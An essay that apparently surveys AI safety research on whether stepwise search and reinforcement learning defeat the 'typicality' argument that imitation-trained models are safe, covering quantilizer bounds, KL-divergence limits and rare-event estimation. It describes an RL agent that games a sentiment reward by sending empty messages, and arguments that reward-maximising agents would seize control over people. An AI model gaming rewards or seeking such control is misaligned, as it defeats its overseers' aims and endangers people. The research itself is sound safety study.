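Selection can move a text out of the band even if the search only ever adds to its end. Suppose a search tosses the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, making 16 tosses at each step and keeping a tail if there is one. It has a 97% chance of producing 100 tails in a row. That sequence has a surprisal of 0.92 nats per toss, above the coin's entropy of 0.67, and plain tossing would produce it less than once in 10³⁹ tries. A proof that plain samples leave the band with exponentially small probability doesn't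 rule this out, because stepwise search can raise the probability of an event by a factor that also grows exponentially with length.

A search doesn't need to reach unusual surprisal to find the kind of output a model would almost never give. Correct proofs can have ordinary surprisal and still be extremely rare as a group, so a search for one can stay inside the band throughout. Text above the band may also be incoherent.

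Xu and colleagues accept that surprising text need not be correct, and one of their experiments supports this. They trained a small model on attempts at logic puzzles that their search had found. When they removed the sub-goals but kept the splicing, the model did about as well as, or worse than, one trained on ordinary samples. Splicing helped only when the search could judge the results.

Splicing did help, since removing it also lowered performance. A simpler explanation is that it combines successes from separate drafts. Suppose a solution has two independent halves and the model gets each right once in 1,000 tries, so one sample in a million is completely correct. A search that can recognise a correct half needs only about 1,000 samples to find a given half, and can then join the two. Ordinary stepwise search gets a similar gain by fixing the first half before it samples the second,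 but splicing can also use a correct second half from a draft whose first half is wrong. This gain doesn't depend on the surprisal of the result.

### Measuring the probability of the target set

Most of these cases lack a measurement of the base model's probability for the whole target set, such as every program that packs the circles at least as well as the one the search found. The probability of that one program is only a lower bound on the set's probability, so it can't show that the set is rare.

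Plain sampling gives an upper bound on the probability that a model succeeds. If none of n independent samples succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the probability is below about 3/n. Ten thousand failures put it below 0.03%, but showing that it is below one in a billion takes 3 billion failures. This method can confirm that best-of-n can't reach an output with a given budget, but it can't distinguish a probability of one in a trillion from one in 10⁴⁰.

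Researchers have developed more efficient ways than plain sampling to estimate how often small models produce rare outputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if the behaviour is too rare to appear in testing. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares methods for estimating how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's most likely next token. The models had one, two or four layers, and each estimate could use only about 65,000 runs. The true probabilities, which the researchers found with much larger samples, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

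The best methods used importance sampling, drawing inputs that favour the chosen token. A second group recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to extreme values. These did worse, but they can work even when nobody can find an input that produces the token. ARC illustrates the idea with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

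These results don't yet carry over to proofs or programs. The experiments drew input tokens independently at random and had the model produce a single output token without sampling, whereas a proof is hundreds of sampled tokens long. ARC suggests two other methods it did not test, forms of particle filtering and splitting.

Both suggestions fit stepwise search well, because a search can estimate how rare its target outputs are as it runs. In the 20-step problem, the search draws 16 candidates per step and continues from a correct one. If it picks at random among the correct candidates and records what fraction of the 16 were correct, the product of the 20 fractions is an estimate of the probability that the model alone writes a correct solution. A run counts as zero if no candidate is correct at some step. Single runs are very noisy, but the average over many runs approaches the true value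 of 4⁻²⁰. Reducing the error to about 10% takes about 3,000 runs, which generate as much text as 48,000 complete samples. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁴ samples for the same accuracy.

The same calculation works for rules that a program can check at every token. A program that masks all tokens containing the letter "e" can add up the probabilities of the tokens it keeps at each step. Multiplying these sums along each text, then averaging the products over many masked texts, estimates the probability that the model would avoid the letter without the mask. Rohatgi and colleagues measured this probability for 32-token stories by plain sampling and got 6 in 10,000. Anyone could check the estimate against that figure and then apply the method to a full page, for which the earlier extrapolation gave about 10⁻⁵⁰.

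An imperfect judge is likely to make the estimate too low. If the step score always rejects a certain kind of correct solution, the search never counts it. Even a judge that rejects nothing can make some routes so unlikely that a few thousand runs miss them. This error favours the claim that a search has reached something rare. One safeguard is to run the same estimate on shorter versions of the problem, where plain sampling can still measure the true probability, and see how far the estimate diverges from the sampled probability as the problems get longer.

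## Does stepwise search defeat the argument that imitation-trained models are too typical to be dangerous?

Some AI safety researchers argue that a model trained only to imitate people is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because people don't write working plans for one. The argument works only if such plans are extremely improbable under the model. Stepwise search can reach extremely improbable outputs, so it is an obvious challenge to the argument.

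### The typicality argument

Cohen and Hutter (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A model that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of anyone. Training a model to imitate people pushes it away from such behaviour, and a more advanced imitator should copy people more closely.

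Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, none of which involves an outside program that chooses among the model's outputs. In one, a user asks the model to continue a story about a superintelligent AI that takes over the world. They reply that a human author can describe the takeover of a fictional world but can't write a plan that would work in the real one, so a good imitator wouldn't write one either. Most of the others suppose that a goal-directed process inside the model takes control of its output.

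*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar limit on ability. A model that predicts people might produce work beyond the ability of anyone it has seen, for instance by predicting someone who could exist in the future, but it can't produce work that no conceivable human could.

### A bound on the harm from selection

In work published in 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a version of this idea that also covers systems with a goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal, called a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, such as the distribution of actions people would take. If it uses the top 10%, each action in that group becomes ten times as probable as in the trusted distribution,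 and every other action has zero probability. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the trusted distribution.

The proof takes one line. Let P(y) be the trusted probability of an output y, Q(y) its probability after selection, and c(y) the harm it does, which is never negative. If Q(y) ≤ n × P(y) for every output, then

Σ Q(y) × c(y) ≤ n × Σ P(y) × c(y).

The bound holds for any goal, however badly specified, because the goal doesn't appear in this inequality. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) also restates Taylor's proof that no better guarantee is possible if we know only the average harm under the trusted distribution.

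Carey shows why the guarantee requires that harm never be negative. Suppose one action in a million does a million units of damage, and another one in a million does a million units of good that the goal doesn't measure. The average side effect is zero, but selection might keep the damaging action and discard the beneficial one. If unmeasured benefits can be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

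Taylor's bound still holds for best-of-n sampling, which never makes an output more than n times as probable. Stepwise search with k candidates at each of H steps raises that limit from n to kᴴ. Suppose, for illustration, that a base model would write something catastrophic once in 10²⁰ answers.

| Method | Largest increase in probability | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per answer |
|---|---|---|
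| One sample | None | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000-fold | 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| Best of a million | A million-fold | 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| 16 candidates at each of 5 steps | A million-fold | 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| 16 candidates at each of 10 steps | A trillion-fold | 1 in 91 million |
| 16 candidates at each of 17 steps | 3 × 10²⁰-fold | No limit |

With best-of-1,000, even a trillion answers would have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a catastrophe. But stepwise search makes the bound useless after 17 steps, which may be less than a page of reasoning.

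Quantilizers have the same weakness if they choose repeatedly. One that picks from the top tenth of actions every day could make a particular 20-day course of action 10²⁰ times as probable. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Carey avoids this compounding by treating the agent's whole strategy for an episode as a single choice.

### Does losing the bound lead to harm?

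The factor kᴴ is a worst case, because a harmful text becomes that much more probable only if it wins every comparison in which it appears. If harmful and harmless candidates tend to score equally well, search barely changes the chance of harm, and if harmful candidates score badly, search reduces it. Losing the bound therefore doesn't imply a catastrophe, but it does make safety depend on the score, whereas the typicality argument was supposed to show that a system is safe whatever its goal.

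The model's typicality offers little protection against a person who deliberately searches for something harmful, if each step is fairly ordinary and the person can score the steps well. For some attacks on software, a program can test each stage by running it. Nobody can test a plan for taking over the world this way, so a judge would have to recognise progress towards something that has never happened. Without a reliable test of the finished plan, even a small share of wrong judgements could ruin the search. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion may therefore hold for such plans even with search, but only as long as nobody can judge them well.

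Search can also find harmful outputs by accident, when they score well for reasons nobody intended. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier arguments that extremely high reward is a warning sign. A reward usually measures only some of what people care about, and maximising it can sacrifice the rest. An agent trying to keep its reward high for a long time would also have to control anything that might interfere, including people. These arguments apply most strongly to agents that act in the world over long periods. A search for a proof that a checker will accept has far less opportunity to do harm.

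A score learned from human judgements may favour familiar text among text close to what the judges saw. But a search soon moves beyond such text, and the score may not reliably reject the strange outputs that the search finds. For example, the step score in the PaLM 2 experiment overrated repetitive filler, and AlphaGo's value network helped to select move 37.

### Limiting the divergence from the base model

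Developers often discourage strange behaviour by penalising KL divergence from the base model during training. They could also cap a search's total KL divergence. But KL divergence is an average, so a cap on it is much weaker than a limit on each output.

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p under the base model, and some system raises this to q. The smallest KL divergence that allows the change is

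q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The next table again uses p = 10⁻²⁰.

| Limit on the system | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No output more than 22,000 times as probable | 1 in 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| KL divergence of at most 1 nat | 2.4% |
| KL divergence of at most 10 nats | 23% |
| KL divergence of at most 20 nats | 45% |

The third limit allows a catastrophe in almost a quarter of all answers, though it might look equivalent to the first because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues write that a KL limit keeps very unlikely outcomes very unlikely, but this is true only if the outcome's surprisal is far larger than the limit. With a limit of 10 nats, the surprisal must be about 1,000 nats to keep the chance below 1%.

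The main concern is that the base model only approximates people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from people to the model is then only 0.01 nats, so training does little to correct the error. A system that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem persists even for an ideal imitator. Their imitator assigns weight to every program that could have produced the human actions in its data, with more weight on shorter programs. Any program that fits those actions can be altered to maximize reward after some event that has never happened. The altered program fits the past equally well, so the data can't rule it out. Its weight relative to the original depends on how many bits the alteration takes to describe.

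If the alteration takes 30 bits, the altered programs keep about a billionth of the total weight. A system can then switch permanently to seeking reward for a one-time penalty of about 21 nats, however long it goes on acting. The penalty is smallest when the triggering event is simple to describe. As data accumulates, the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

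To test whether real models have a similar weakness, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The open model Mixtral played the student and was also the base model. A small sentiment model set the agent's reward, from 0 to 1, based on how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

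The agents, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages. These tended to produce empty replies from the student, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Starting this pattern used most of the budget, but continuing it used very little, because the model readily predicts more empty messages after the first few. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

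When the researchers made conversations longer without raising the total budget, silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They therefore recommend thinking in terms of total divergence, even though a budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens sounds tight at an average of only 0.04 nats per token. The experiment used training instead of search, but a search under the same cap could in principle find the same behaviour. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence was simple for reasons other than maximising reward, and nobody can build the ideal imitator in the theorem.

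The proposed remedy is a cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the person for help. Suppose one plausible model gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and another gives them 80%, 20% and 0%. The imitator gives them 70%, 20% and 0%, and asks for help 10% of the time. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, any KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person, so any finite limit rules out actions the person would never take.

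This protection has drawbacks. The system sometimes stops to ask for help, though less often over time. Computing the cautious probabilities exactly is infeasible, and in 2024 the researchers had no practical approximation to test. They also accept that ruling out radically inhuman behaviour could limit how capable a system becomes.

### Sampling instead of maximising

Another way to keep part of the guarantee is to select less strongly at each step. A quantilizer that chooses at each of 20 steps would have to pick from the top 71% every time to keep the total increase in any output's probability below 1,000-fold. Aminian and colleagues studied a smoother form of best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to e^(β × score). At β = 0 this is plain sampling, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. They found that smoothing reduces the harm from an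 inaccurate score.

The smoother rule also limits how fast selection compounds. If scores run from 0 to 1, each step multiplies a candidate's probability by at most e^β. With β = 0.5, 20 steps can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, however many candidates the search draws. But in the 20-step problem, even with perfect scoring, the rule raises the chance of each correct step only from 25% to about 35%. The chance of a complete solution is then about one in a billion, which is 1,100 times higher than with plain sampling but still too low to be useful.

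If a limit on how much a search can raise an output's probability applies equally to all outputs, it also restricts correct solutions to hard problems. To solve the 20-step problem half the time, a search must make correct solutions about 5 × 10¹¹ times as probable as they were without it. If the limit is lower than that, the search can't solve the problem that often.

But a search can solve the problem without making harmful outputs kᴴ times as probable. Sampling steps in proportion to their exact value multiplies the probability of every successful output by only 1/μ, where μ is the base model's chance of success. This factor is about 10¹² for the 20-step problem, compared with a worst case of about 10²⁴ for 16 candidates per step. With a catastrophe rate of 1 in 10²⁰, Taylor's bound would still limit the chance of catastrophe to about 1 in 91 million. The guarantee can still hold under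 stepwise search if harmful outputs are much rarer than useful ones, the search samples steps instead of maximising, and its scores are accurate. In practice the scores are imperfect, and nobody knows how rare the harmful outputs are.

Carey tested the trade-off on three simple games whose rewards didn't match what the designer wanted. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the reward measured how far it leaned. Reinforcement learning earned high rewards in all three games by exploiting the mismatch, but it did worse at the intended task than quantilizers trained on the top-scoring human demonstrations.

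Quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation. In the hopping game, imitating the top 1% of demonstrations worked much better than imitating all of them. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in a driving game and in video pinball, the only game where Taylor's guarantee applied. The guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, while Carey's programs learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

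### Are current models still imitators?

Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitation. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents and long-term planners, which are trained for competence instead of human likeness and which they consider a serious risk. A language model combined with a strong search and a long-term goal is closer to a planner. Search therefore doesn't refute their claim about the model alone, but adding it can produce a system that the claim doesn't cover, even though the model itself is unchanged.

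The argument already doesn't apply to most current models, because developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning. Like stepwise search, this training can compound the effect of repeated selection. Suppose a developer draws 16 answers to each prompt, keeps the best one, trains the model to write the answers it kept, and repeats this with the new model. Each round can make an answer up to 16 times as probable, so ten rounds can make it up to 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, times as probable.

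If training copied the selected answers perfectly and no two scores were equal, ten such rounds would give exactly the same distribution as picking the best of 16¹⁰ (about a trillion) answers from the original model. If F is the chance that an answer from the original model scores no higher than some level, that chance becomes F¹⁶ after one round, F²⁵⁶ after two, and so on. An output can therefore be typical of the final model even though the original imitator would almost never write it.

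This process doesn't need to judge unfinished text, but the score has to reward partial success. If the score only records a pass or a fail and all 16 answers fail, the choice among them is random and the round changes nothing. Real training is also imperfect and often penalizes divergence, so these factors are upper limits.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers dispute how far reinforcement learning moves models beyond their original abilities. The dispute mostly concerns training on problems with checkable answers, where the model makes many attempts and training raises the probability of those that pass. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up when both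 had many. They concluded that training mainly makes a model more likely to use lines of reasoning it could already produce.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in Qwen3-4B on 120 competition problems from the AIME. They also built a hybrid of the original and trained models. It sampled each token from the original model unless the two models' first choices differed, in which case it used the trained model's choice. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once.

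| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

On this benchmark, training mostly increased the frequency of solutions the original model could already reach. If it had made many astronomically rare solutions common, the trained model would have solved more problems than the original even with 256 attempts each, and it didn't. At 256 attempts, the hybrid's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the original was not. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't show that training creates lines of reasoning unavailable to the original model.

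In the main experiment, the hybrid took the trained model's token at about 4% of positions, yet it recovered 90.5% of the improvement on single attempts. Making the original model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, alone recovered 35% of the improvement. But rules that forced the model to write "Wait" at certain points made it much worse. Favouring texts to which the original model already gave high probability brought no consistent gain on AIME problems, so the trained model's choices contained information that this method couldn't supply.

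These figures also show that the probability of a single text can be misleading. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so it replaced about 249 tokens per answer. Under the original model, any token other than its first choice has a probability of at most 1/2. An answer with 249 such replacements is at least 2²⁴⁹, or about 10⁷⁵, times as probable under the hybrid as under the original model. Yet the hybrid was only about twice as likely to solve a problem on one attempt. Taylor's bound would therefore give no useful limit on harm from such a system, even if it were no more dangerous than the original.

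*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary training might not reach harder problems. A common training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. On average over five models, ordinary training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points.

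Cai and colleagues then had a teacher write solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve, trained the model on those solutions, and continued with reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, the share of problems the models solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models. Because the teacher's solutions supplied outside information, this gain isn't evidence that reinforcement learning alone can do the same. They also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training did extend what models could solve.

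*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can create new abilities by improving the simple skills that longer solutions combine. In the 20-step example, if training raises the chance of each correct step from 25% to 90%, the chance of a complete solution rises from about 1 in a trillion to 12%. This would be a new ability at the level of whole solutions, even though each step only uses an existing skill more reliably. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about different tasks. The ties at 256 attempts suggest that such large gains were not common on the competition problems, but those experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and much less training than the leading models receive.

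### New mathematics in 2026

The strongest public models have since produced mathematics that no person had written. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, Anthropic's Fable had helped find a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but very unlikely to be found by brute-force search.

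These results count against versions of the typicality argument that assume a model can write only what people have already written. They are weaker evidence against the claim by Hubinger and colleagues, since a human mathematician might have found the same counterexample eventually. They also don't show whether, or how much, stepwise search contributed, because reinforcement learning, long reasoning within a single sample and repeated attempts could also have played a part. Separating these factors would require knowing how often the same model finds the result without search. Tao's remark makes blind enumeration an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a search guided by a model that already favours promising constructions.

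Search is also unusually well suited to finding counterexamples, because a short calculation shows whether one is correct. Few large-scale harmful plans can be tested so easily and reliably before someone carries them out.
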